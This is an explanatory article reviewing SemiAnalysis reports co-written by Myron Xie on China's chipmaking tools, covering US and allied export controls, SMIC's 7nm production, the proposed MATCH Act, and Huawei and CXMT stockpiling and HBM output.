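# Myron Xie's reporting on China's chipmaking equipment industry

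## Chipmaking tools and Myron Xie's coverage of them

Myron Xie is an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the semiconductor and AI supply chain. Since 2023, Xie has co-written several reports that deal wholly or partly with how Chinese chipmakers get their production machines and how American, Dutch and Japanese export controls affect that supply. The industry calls these machines wafer fabrication equipment (WFE), or "tools" for short. Toolmakers are the companies that build them, and fabs are the factories that use them to make chips on silicon discs called wafers. Chinese fabs still buy much of their equipment abroad, so the controls can hold the fabs back only until they can stockpile enough foreign tools or replace them with Chinese ones.

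### How a fab makes one layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a fab repeats roughly the same cycle for each one. First, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist on top. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask to print the circuit pattern into the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool removes the film in the uncovered areas. Cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist, polishing tools flatten the surface, inspection tools check for faults, and the wafer goes back for its next film.

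The cycle repeats many times. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the 7nm process of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. Small failure rates compound over that many layers. If each of 60 layers came out right 99% of the time, only about 55% of the chips would work; at 99.9%, about 94% would. The share of chips that work, called the yield, largely determines whether a process makes money.

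A fab also cannot make up for a missing type of tool with more of another. Excellent etchers are no use if the fab cannot print patterns on the wafer. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how quickly one gap can threaten a whole production line. In April 2025 the Korean toolmaker Hanmi, angry that the memory maker SK Hynix had ordered from a competitor, withdrew its service engineers from Hynix's plants. Hanmi's machines bond memory chips into stacks, a packaging step after the wafer work. The machines stayed in place, but Patel, Xie and Bennett thought Hynix was months, perhaps weeks, from being unable to ship its most important products. Servicing therefore matters almost as much as sales, and a control that covers only new machines leaves the installed ones running.

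Lithography limits how fine a chip's patterns can be, and most of the argument over export controls is about two kinds of lithography machine. Immersion DUV tools print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water and are the most advanced kind that foreign firms sell to China. EUV tools use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a much shorter wavelength. Chipmakers use them for the most advanced chips, and no supplier has ever exported one to China. TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers have built an EUV prototype by reverse-engineering older machines, but described what Chinese fabs can do with immersion DUV as the more pressing worry.

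They can do multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes to get features finer than a single exposure allows. It is slow, and the extra passes usually require extra deposition and etch steps. It also requires good overlay, the accuracy with which one printed layer lines up with another. Engineers measure overlay in nanometres, and a smaller number is better. The method is well proven. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wafer Wars* that TSMC and Intel both reached 7nm with it. "7nm" is the name of a node, a generation of chipmaking process, and nothing on the chip has to measure seven nanometres.

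### Who makes the tools

Lithography is the most concentrated of these markets. Dutch suppliers, which in practice means ASML, took 79% of world lithography sales in 2024, and Japanese suppliers took 17%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. American firms, led by Applied Materials and Lam Research, held 61% of the deposition market. American firms also held 59% of the market for dry etch, which removes material with a plasma, and Japanese suppliers held 29%. Lam is the largest etch company. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, sells etch and deposition tools as well as machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it. KLA, an American company, specialises in inspection and measurement. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) lists all five companies among the firms that still dominate the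 world market.

Four Chinese toolmakers come up repeatedly in this subject:

- Naura, a state-backed company that dates from 2001, makes etch and deposition tools among others and ranked fifth in the world by 2025 sales, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).
- AMEC, in Shanghai, is mainly an etch company, and it entered the market for chemical vapour deposition tools in 2024.
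- SMEE, also in Shanghai, makes lithography machines, and in 2024 it had about 4% of world sales of i-line tools, an older type for older chips.
- SiCarrier is a toolmaker that Huawei set up to copy foreign machines, in the account of Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

SMEE is no longer the only Chinese maker of lithography machines. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported, citing a single unnamed source, that a group led by Shanghai Aishengna had begun producing immersion DUV machines (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026).

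Figures for Chinese progress need care because they measure different things. The localization rate is the share of tools that Chinese makers supply. It varies considerably depending on whether one counts machines or their value, new orders or all installed tools, and all steps or only the easy ones. CSET's percentages measure each country's share of world sales. They are based on companies' self-reported revenue, and the data do not record where tools were sold, so they cannot show which tools Chinese fabs have. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim of a 90% Chinese share of key components in its own front-end machines, which a company could reach while selling hardly any machines.

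### The controls

Some tools, especially EUV machines, are on a control list that applies to all of China. Other rules depend on the customer. The US Entity List names organisations to which nobody may export controlled goods without a licence. End-use controls restrict a tool according to what the buyer will make with it, so an etcher that is legal to sell to a fab making older chips may be illegal to sell to one making 7nm chips. End-use controls are the hardest to police because most tools that work at 7nm also work at 28nm.

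American export rules normally apply to a foreign-made tool when its US content exceeds 25%, the de minimis threshold, as Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) explain in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. If the threshold were zero, any American part, software or design would be enough, and they say every tool that Tokyo Electron ships has some. Washington would then decide what Japanese and Dutch companies may sell. Japan and the Netherlands have broadly matched the American country-wide lists but, at the time of that report, had not matched the Entity List or the end-use rules.

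The main rounds so far:

- October 2022: the United States restricts sales to China of powerful AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips. Patel and colleagues describe the targets as logic chips below 14nm, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and DRAM (a computer's ordinary working memory) with a half-pitch of 18nm or less, the half-pitch being half the distance between repeated features.
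- May 2023: Japan announces controls on important tools and materials, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* records.
- June 2023: the Netherlands restricts ASML's more precise immersion DUV machines, along with some deposition tools.
- October 2023: the United States tightens its limits on AI chips and brings its tool list largely into line with the Dutch and Japanese ones, going further on lithography.
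- December 2024: the United States restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors need, from about the HBM2E generation upwards. It announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by the 31st. It also added Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List that month, among them Hwatsing, which makes polishing tools.

The MATCH Act would add a further round of export controls. The bill would ban exports of immersion DUV tools to all of China and names Naura, AMEC, SMEE and SiCarrier among the companies it covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines there, as IO+ reported in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A House committee passed it by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026. In early December it was still a proposal, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob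 Jetten, was calling it "extremely unwise", as quoted in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

### Xie's part in the reporting

Xie officially covers AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models) and HBM rather than equipment, according to SemiAnalysis' staff profile, *Myron Xie*. He leads the firm's Accelerator & HBM Model, which forecasts demand for both, and has degrees in commerce and law from Monash University. His work on memory involves equipment because a manufacturer converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM mostly has to add machines: etchers to cut vertical holes through the silicon, and deposition and plating tools to fill them. A forecast of how many AI processors China can build soon therefore depends partly on what equipment CXMT, the country's main DRAM maker, has been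 able to buy.

Six reports with Xie's byline bear on the subject:

- 12 September 2023: *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, by Dylan Patel, Afzal Ahmad and Xie, about the 7nm phone chip that SMIC made for Huawei.
- 24 October 2023: *Wafer Wars*, by Patel, Xie, Daniel Nishball and Wega Chu, about that month's American rules.
- 3 January 2024: *Intel GenAI For Yield, TSMC CFET & 3D Stacking*, by Patel, Jeff Koch, Xie and two others. It is a round-up of the IEDM, an annual conference on electron devices, and includes a passage on a paper by CXMT that the authors read as an open admission of breaking the controls.
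- 12 August 2025: *Scaling the Memory Wall*, by Patel, Xie, Tanj Bennett and two others, about HBM, with a few paragraphs on China.
- 8 September 2025: *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, AJ Kourabi, Xie and Koch, about what limits Huawei's output of AI processors.
- 23 June 2026: *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, by Ray Wang, Xie, Patel and three others.

Writers on Chinese chipmaking often cite *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (28 October 2024), but it is not on the list because Patel, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros and Sravan Kundojjala wrote it. Readers could easily mistake it for Xie's work because the September 2025 report, which Xie did co-write, quotes its estimate of Huawei's spending on tools. The bylines on the six reports don't show which parts Xie wrote, so a claim in any of them is attributable to all of its co-authors.

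The six reports contain little about Chinese toolmakers. The free text of the September 2023, October 2023, September 2025 and June 2026 reports hardly discusses Naura, AMEC or SMEE. The June 2026 report has a chapter on CXMT's domestic and foreign equipment, but only paying SemiAnalysis subscribers can read it. SemiAnalysis's public reporting is much stronger on how foreign tools get into Chinese fabs than on how good the Chinese replacements are.

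Many of the numbers are the firm's own estimates or come from people it does not name. The authors sometimes acknowledge this. In September 2023 they based a figure for SMIC's defect rate on "a few soft remarks" from sources in China, conceded that hearsay was not enough, and also argued from published microscope images and the small variation between phones that users had tested. At other times they give a result without showing how they reached it. In the January 2024 report, they estimated CXMT's equipment spending for that year at $7 billion, citing the firm's equipment model and supply-chain sources.

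Some of the estimates can be checked against later ones, with mixed results. In January 2024, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to ship HBM3E in mid-2025. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues found that it was still struggling to supply eight-high stacks of HBM3, the previous generation. The September 2025 report gives inconsistent figures, expecting CXMT to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 but elsewhere to be making 257,000 a month in 2026. The reports also contain technical errors. *Wafer Wars*, for example, describes anisotropic etching as sideways and isotropic etching as vertical, when an anisotropic etch normally cuts straight down and an isotropic one removes material in all directions. The reports are still useful, but their explanations of rules and loopholes seem more reliable than their forecasts for a given year.

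SemiAnalysis also has a commercial stake in the subject. Its newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers, and it sells data models and consulting to the industry and its investors. Its *Core Research* page advertises scenario models for export controls. Because its clients include both chip companies and investors, it is hard to say whether or how this stake affects the analysis. The authors' policy views are clearer, since in September 2025 they wanted the Trump administration to put CXMT on the Entity List immediately.

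## SMIC: making 7nm chips with imported tools

Xie's first report on the subject, in September 2023, was about the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made on a 7nm process called N+2. Huawei had just released the chip, less than a year after the United States restricted tools for making logic chips below 14nm. Patel and colleagues concluded that the controls were failing.

They could test the process itself fairly well because the Kirin and a 2022 Qualcomm chip made by Samsung both contain the A510, a small processor core that Arm designs and licenses to many companies. Since the core's design is the same in both chips, most of any difference in performance should come from the factory. The two cores were about level in speed and power use, although Samsung's process was nominally a generation ahead. The comparison makes SMIC look somewhat better than it should, since they also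 say that Samsung's process suffered from poor yield.

Some commentators put SMIC's yield at only 10%. Xie and co-authors cite sources in China who gave a defect rate of about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on its 5nm and 6nm processes. In the simplest model, the share of chips without a defect is e^(−DA), where D is the defect rate and A is the chip's area. At the reported rate, a phone chip of one square centimetre would yield 87%, and an AI processor of eight square centimetres about 33%. The rate is hearsay, and the formula ignores chips that work but run too slowly or too hot to sell. But for random defects alone to reduce a phone chip's yield to 10%, the rate would have to be about 2.3 per square centimetre, about 16 times the reported rate.

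### How SMIC got the tools

The report makes two separate arguments about supply, and one is much better supported than the other.

The weaker one concerns deposition, etch, cleaning and inspection. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC exploited the overlap between the tools used for 28nm and those used for 7nm or even 5nm. It falsely told suppliers that the tools it ordered were for 28nm lines, which the rules permitted, then used them to make 7nm chips. They add that SMIC was expanding its 28nm production much less than it claimed, and that some people at the toolmakers may have known. Meanwhile, the US government kept granting export licences, even though an earlier SMIC process, N+1, had already crossed the US limits.

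The report cites no shipping record or named witness for the diversion. A month later, Patel and colleagues reported that executives at Lam Research disputed the general charge. The executives said that Lam followed strict guidelines and that such diversion was probably much rarer than people feared. Lam was then earning 48% of its revenue in China, so they had an incentive to think so. The Kirin proves that SMIC had a complete set of 7nm tools, but not how SMIC got each one. Some of them may have arrived before October 2022.

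ASML could still legally sell and service its NXT:1980 series of immersion scanners in China, so the argument about lithography doesn't depend on any deception. TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, had used the original model, the 1980i, to bring its own 7nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield. The rule was meant to stop production below 14nm, so leaving this scanner on sale was a flaw in its design, which anyone could check against TSMC's history.

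### How many wafers 15 scanners can print

Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC's first 7nm fab would have 15 advanced immersion scanners by the middle of 2024. They thought it could "very easily" reach 30,000 wafers a month. They don't write out the sum, but their inputs reproduce it if one adds a 30-day month of 720 hours:

15 scanners × 165 passes an hour × 720 hours ÷ 60 passes per wafer = 29,700 wafers a month

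A pass here means one exposure of one wafer. The authors got the figure of 165 by halving the 330 an hour that ASML claimed for its newest 1980 model, because they assumed that SMIC used an older model and gave each wafer twice the dose of light. Halving is probably too harsh, because a scanner also spends time loading and aligning wafers, and a higher dose doesn't lengthen those steps.

Two other assumptions matter more. The sum has every scanner running every hour of the month, which no fab achieves. It also sends all 60 passes through the best scanners, when older machines could handle many of the layers that are not critical. The errors pull in opposite directions:

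| Scanner uptime | Passes on the best scanners | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 29,700 |
| 85% | 60 | 25,200 |
| 100% | 50 | 35,600 |
| 85% | 50 | 30,300 |

If only the 40 critical layers used the 1980-model machines and the other ten passes moved to older ones, a realistic uptime of 85% would give about 37,900, almost the same as the original estimate.

The count of 60 could also be too low, because the report refers to "layers" and multipatterning prints some layers in two or more passes. If 20 of the 60 needed a second exposure, each wafer would make 80 passes and output at full uptime would fall to about 22,300. A rumour from China that the fab would reach 50,000 wafers a month seems optimistic but not absurd. At 50 passes per wafer, that output would require about 230 passes an hour with no downtime, or about 270 at 85% uptime. ASML's claimed maximum was 330.

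All of this assumes that lithography is the only limit, and the number of scanners is a rumour. In October 2023 Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's actual 7nm capacity at nearly 20,000 wafers a month. The exact figure matters less than how few machines are needed. ASML aimed to be able to build 600 DUV machines of all kinds a year by 2025, and 15 is a fortieth of that. Export controls that let through even a small share of ASML's output would therefore let through enough scanners for a 7nm fab.

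The conversion from wafers to AI processors is less certain. The September report says that at 50% yield, 30,000 wafers a month could supply more than 10 million chips a year the size of Nvidia's H100, about eight square centimetres. But the report's defect rate implies a yield of about a third for a chip that large, which would cut the total to roughly 6.5 million. Designers can recover some of the loss by selling faulty chips with the defective parts switched off.

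### The 5nm forecast

The report predicted that SMIC could use the same scanners for its next process, N+3, at a bearable cost. It expected N+3 to fit more than 130 million transistors into a square millimetre, which would make it a true 5nm process. It estimated that SMIC's lithography costs would be 55% to 60% higher without EUV. Lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so the total would rise by 16.5% to 18%, which the report rounded up to about 20%.

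Rounding up was reasonable, because the extra passes also require extra etch and deposition steps, which the 30% doesn't include. If those steps raised the other 70% of the cost by 5%, the total increase would be 20% to 21.5%. Yield could matter far more. If an EUV process yielded 80% and SMIC's yielded 60%, a wafer that cost 18% more would produce working chips that cost 57% more each. The authors acknowledged that yield would probably suffer and the real increase would be higher, but they didn't estimate it. They expected state subsidies to cover the difference, and subsidies might well do so for a limited number of chips that Beijing badly wanted.

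They predicted that Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions stayed as they were. In December 2025, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC had made Huawei's Kirin 9030 with its N+3 process. It found N+3 denser than SMIC's 7nm process but still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. The new process arrived on schedule but was not yet true 5nm. The restrictions had also tightened since the forecast, which had assumed they would not change.

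### The October 2023 rules

Five weeks after the September report, the United States tried to close the gap in lithography controls with a new rule. Patel and colleagues explain that the Dutch controls of June 2023 covered scanners with an overlay below 1.5nm, which stopped ASML from shipping the NXT:2000i and later models but not the 1980 series. The American rule raised the limit to 2.4nm, which covered the 1980 series as well.

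The machines between the two limits were Dutch, and the Dutch government had chosen not to restrict them. Washington brought them under US export controls by lowering the de minimis threshold for American content to 0%. ASML could in principle avoid the controls by removing the American technology from the machines, but the authors thought this would take many years because the light source and the overlay control technology both depend on American technology.

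The report swaps the definitions of anisotropic and isotropic etching, and the etch rules make sense only when these are corrected. The 2022 rules covered only anisotropic (directional) dry etch tools. The 2023 rules added isotropic tools, which can also cut sideways beneath a film, and wet etch tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. To make the newest transistors, a fab stacks thin silicon sheets with silicon-germanium between them, then removes the silicon-germanium from the side without damaging the silicon. SMIC's 7nm process uses an older type of transistor, so this part of the rules hardly hindered it.

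The scanner rule also had a large gap. It applied only where the buyer would use the machine to develop or produce "advanced-node" chips. Patel and colleagues understood this to cover only two SMIC fabs, SN1 and SN2, and to let every other SMIC site keep receiving 1980-series scanners. ASML told investors that the rule affected "a handful of fabs", while China had more than 100 built or under construction. The company expected to lose 10% to 15% of its shipments to China. Patel and colleagues calculated that this was 5% to 7% of ASML's total revenue, in a quarter when rush orders had raised China's share to 46%.

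A company could exploit the gap in two ways. It could buy a scanner for a permitted fab and move it to a forbidden one, which the authors thought a motivated company could certainly do. They don't discuss how hard the move would be. The company would have to dismantle, reinstall and recalibrate the machine, and customers normally rely on ASML's engineers for that work. The company could also leave the machine where it is and later change what the fab makes, which an inspection in the first year would not catch. The authors give CXMT as an example of a fab that could start out as "mature" and become advanced later.

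### Could China service the scanners itself?

Once scanners are in the country, the remaining way to restrict their use is to stop maintaining them. Patel and colleagues did not expect this to work for long. They wrote that China should be able to service all of these machines domestically within two years, which would have been by October 2025, but gave no evidence for the date. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the September report, which put limits on servicing second in a list of 20 measures that could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks". If the forecast was right, those limits would have lost most of their effect by late 2025.

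Later events count somewhat against the forecast. In November 2026, ASML's service business in China was still important enough that American lawmakers tried to ban it and the Dutch government defended it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the ban, argues that DUV scanners need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that without it Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years. Even by that estimate, the machines would keep running for some time.

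Chinese fabs have not had to manage without ASML, so none of this tests whether they could. A customer with access to the maker's engineers will normally use them, even if its own staff could do the work. Servicing tasks also vary widely in difficulty, and Chinese technicians might handle routine maintenance years before they could replace a light source or restore a scanner's overlay after a fault. The claim that they could service "all" of these machines by 2025 looks too confident, but if ASML's servicing were cut off, they would probably prove more capable than supporters of a cut-off expect.

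### The MATCH Act

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 13 April. The act would put into law the first two measures on the September 2023 list, which limit immersion scanners and servicing. It deals with most of the gaps that Patel and colleagues had described.

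The scanner ban would no longer depend on what a fab makes. Selling any immersion DUV machine to anyone in China would require a licence, which the government's policy would be to refuse. The only exception would be for existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate. The same policy would apply to transfers within China, so moving a scanner from one Chinese company's fab to another would also be a breach. The restrictions would also cover tools for making vertical connections through silicon, which the October 2023 report had listed among the things "left wide open".

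For some companies, the bill goes beyond particular tools. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the office of Rep. Baumgartner, the bill's House sponsor, names SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, the flash-memory maker YMTC and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong. The bill would cover all of their fabs, so it would no longer matter whether a tool was going to SN1 or another SMIC site. The 0% threshold would apply to everything they buy, so a single American component would bring a cleaning tool under the controls.

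The definition of servicing is broad and includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even sharing good maintenance practices. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who answered a technical question from SMIC by phone would be providing a service.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If one did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's tools. A single waiver could add up to 90 days for a government already taking steps to comply. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the controls on allied tools would be due around the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the waiver. That would give Chinese fabs five to eight months to buy whatever they can, and the text mentions the risk of stockpiling during a delay.

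The House committee that approved the bill in April softened a provision on cryogenic etch, which cuts deep holes at very low temperatures. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill still includes the limits on immersion DUV, the five companies and the 150-day deadline. Tom's Hardware considers the shift of power from the Commerce Department to Congress the biggest change in the bill. Commerce has written the chip controls since 2022 and can rewrite them, but it would have much less freedom to loosen controls that Congress had put into law.

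The Dutch government objects first to the bill's jurisdiction, telling POLITICO that its reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). That loss would be serious, but ASML has record sales and could survive it.

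ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese tools, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament made a similar point to American lawmakers. A total ban would give Chinese fabs a stronger reason to buy a poor domestic scanner. But a Chinese group had reportedly begun producing immersion machines by July 2026, while ASML was still selling in China, so continued sales have not prevented the attempt to develop domestic tools.

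By 5 December 2026 the bill had not become law. Its supporters hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The two chambers still have to agree on one text.

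Reports differ on whether the MATCH Act is already in the defence bill. The Dutch news agency ANP wrote on 2 December that it was, that Congress would vote around mid-December, and that the measure was almost certain to pass while it remained attached (Dagblad010, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*, 2026). But Quell had written on 26 November only that lawmakers wanted to attach it, and on 5 December 葉 described Congress as still trying to. The latest report is probably the safest guide. The Dutch prime minister was also still planning to appeal directly to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). If the measure misses the defence bill and does not pass separately, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

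## Huawei and CXMT: stockpiling foreign tools and building substitutes

Chinese fabs have previously rushed to buy tools ahead of new controls. In the third quarter of 2023, just before the October rules, China accounted for nearly half of both ASML's and Lam's revenue, and Lam's Chinese sales rose 102% in one quarter, to $1.671 billion. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel and colleagues attributed the jump mainly to rush orders. They estimated that ASML, Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron together sold $8.7 billion of tools to China that quarter, 50% more than their previous record. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron had not yet reported results, so the estimate assumes that China's share of their sales was similar.

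The toolmakers gave a more ordinary explanation. ASML said that other customers had postponed deliveries, which let it fill Chinese orders, and that most of the machines were for older kinds of chips used in electric cars, communications and renewable energy. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected no peak in Chinese demand in 2023 or 2024. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said that Chinese customers had multi-year plans. Patel and colleagues called ASML's account "convenient to say the least". Investment in tools had usually risen and fallen together in China and elsewhere, but this time it was rebounding only in China.

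Lam's 102% rise in sales to China is less suspicious than it looks because the previous quarter was poor. The $1,671 million total was only 9% more than a year earlier and 4% above the 2021 record. Weak orders elsewhere also pushed up China's share of Lam's sales. Both explanations can be true, since a company planning a fab for older chips has good reason to buy its tools early if it fears a ban. Chinese companies had just seen Lam's sales to the flash-memory maker YMTC, perhaps Lam's largest customer, disappear after the United States restricted YMTC in 2022.

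### The gap between American and allied rules

Chinese companies can keep stockpiling after a US ban because the allies rarely act together. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues explained that Washington routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules, reasoning that their governments have their own controls. Those governments match the American rules about six months later, or never. In the meantime, Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment from Japanese suppliers, who charge extra for fast delivery, while American suppliers are shut out of the sales. Many important suppliers were earning well over 40% of their revenue in China.

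The first round of controls fits this description because Japan took seven months to follow the United States, and the Netherlands took eight. Patel and colleagues add that neither ally had matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted tool could still reach China through a third country.

In the month between the announcement of the December 2024 HBM rule and its compliance deadline, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, by the same report's estimate. Including earlier shipments and those from other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million. HBM is easier to stockpile than machinery because it needs no cleanroom or maintenance, but buyers stockpile both for the same reason.

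### Huawei buys tools to use and to copy

*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, which Patel and colleagues wrote without Xie, estimated that Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking tools in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest customer in 2024. It projected that the network of fabs around Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools that year, 27% more than in 2023.

Huawei is on the Entity List, but many companies in its network are not. One of them, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which makes advanced logic chips and is on the list. Pengjin could legally import everything PXW needed except a few tools, such as EUV machines, that no one in China may buy. Patel and colleagues think it absurd to expect the two companies to share nothing. They are probably right, although satellite photographs show where the buildings are but not whose machines are inside.

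The September 2025 report says that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, some for its fabs and some to take apart and copy, but it doesn't say how much went to each purpose. The total is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023 and therefore $13 billion over two years. The two reports may be counting different companies. Either way, Huawei has bought far more tools than it would need just for copying.

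SiCarrier, the toolmaker that Huawei created, had recently raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues say the money is going into fabs that serve Huawei and employ Huawei's staff. It is unclear how much is left for designing machines.

Engineers can learn from a foreign tool without taking it apart. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Chinese fabs often install a domestic tool right beside the foreign one and constantly run the same experiments on both. Engineers can then adjust the Chinese tool until its wafers match the foreign tool's. Toolmakers outside China can't easily get this help, because it requires a working production line and a customer willing to use wafers to test an inferior machine. Foreign tools stockpiled ahead of a ban therefore also serve as reference machines for developing Chinese replacements.

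### CXMT's stockpile

CXMT could keep importing tools partly because its main process was just outside the controls. The process was below the 18nm half-pitch limit set in October 2022, but the 2023 rules calculated half-pitch differently, which put the same process above the limit, as Patel and colleagues describe. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17nm or 18.5nm to 19nm. Patel and colleagues hint that lobbying by Applied Materials, which had earned more than $3 billion from CXMT, may have helped, but they give no evidence of a connection.

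In 2024 CXMT expected the United States to put it on the Entity List and bought several years' worth of tools in advance. The United States did not list it in that December's round of controls and still had not done so by September 2025. CXMT has been on a separate Pentagon list of companies linked by the Pentagon to the Chinese military since January 2025 and is suing to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). That list does not stop anyone from selling it tools. In November 2026 Senator Cotton was calling for a ban on CXMT in the American market, according to Seyfferth's *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (2026).

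CXMT's stockpile apparently did not contain enough of the machines needed to make HBM. A manufacturer has to cut and fill vertical holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, glue the wafer to a carrier, grind down the back until the metal shows, and add tiny solder bumps to both sides. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, published in August 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the tools for these vias are the main bottleneck in converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM. They forecast that CXMT's capacity for the vias would match Micron's by the end of the year. Four weeks later, the September report said that CXMT had not yet built out the tooling for the conversion.

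The September report was much closer. It forecast that CXMT's total capacity would be 300,000 wafers a month, about 13% above the roughly 265,000 that Wang and colleagues estimated in June 2026 for the end of 2025. They estimated that CXMT was using only about 5,000 of those wafers a month for HBM, which was under 2% of its capacity and about 1% of the world's supply of HBM wafers.

CXMT could still buy much of the equipment it lacked. In September 2025 it was getting advanced equipment for the vias from Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found in 2026 that export controls still didn't cover Tokyo Electron's etchers for this step, though they did cover Lam's. Controls also covered Hanmi's advanced bonding machines, but according to the September report, CXMT could instead run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost.

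### From memory stacks to AI processors

The shortage of HBM matters because Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend series, depend on it. The Ascend 910C, its best model in 2025, uses eight stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026:

2,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per processor = 250,000 processors

Patel and colleagues gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000 processors, although the upper figure would need 2.4 million stacks. Some processors also fail when the manufacturer joins the memory to the logic chips. If 80% survived, as Epoch AI assumes, 2 million stacks would make only 200,000 processors. Huawei made about 805,000 Ascends in 2025, nearly all of them dependent on foreign memory. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out around the end of that year and concluded that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

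CXMT's yields were one reason to expect so few stacks. For its eight-high stacks of HBM3, Wang and colleagues in June 2026 modelled a yield of 35% for the memory chips on the wafer and 70% for the stacking:

0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25%

Taller stacks have lower yields because each extra chip adds another chance of failure. If all the stacking losses came from bonding, a 70% yield over eight bonds would mean each bond succeeded 95.6% of the time. Twelve bonds would then yield 59%, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

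Later reporting is consistent with these estimates. In October 2026, two unnamed sources told Reuters that CXMT's yield on HBM3E, the next generation, was 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). At a 25% yield, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good chips. One of the sources expected limited production to begin within two months, and one said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already reported production in small quantities, which may have been the samples CXMT sent to customers. The September 2025 report was therefore right that CXMT would probably manage some HBM3E in 2026.

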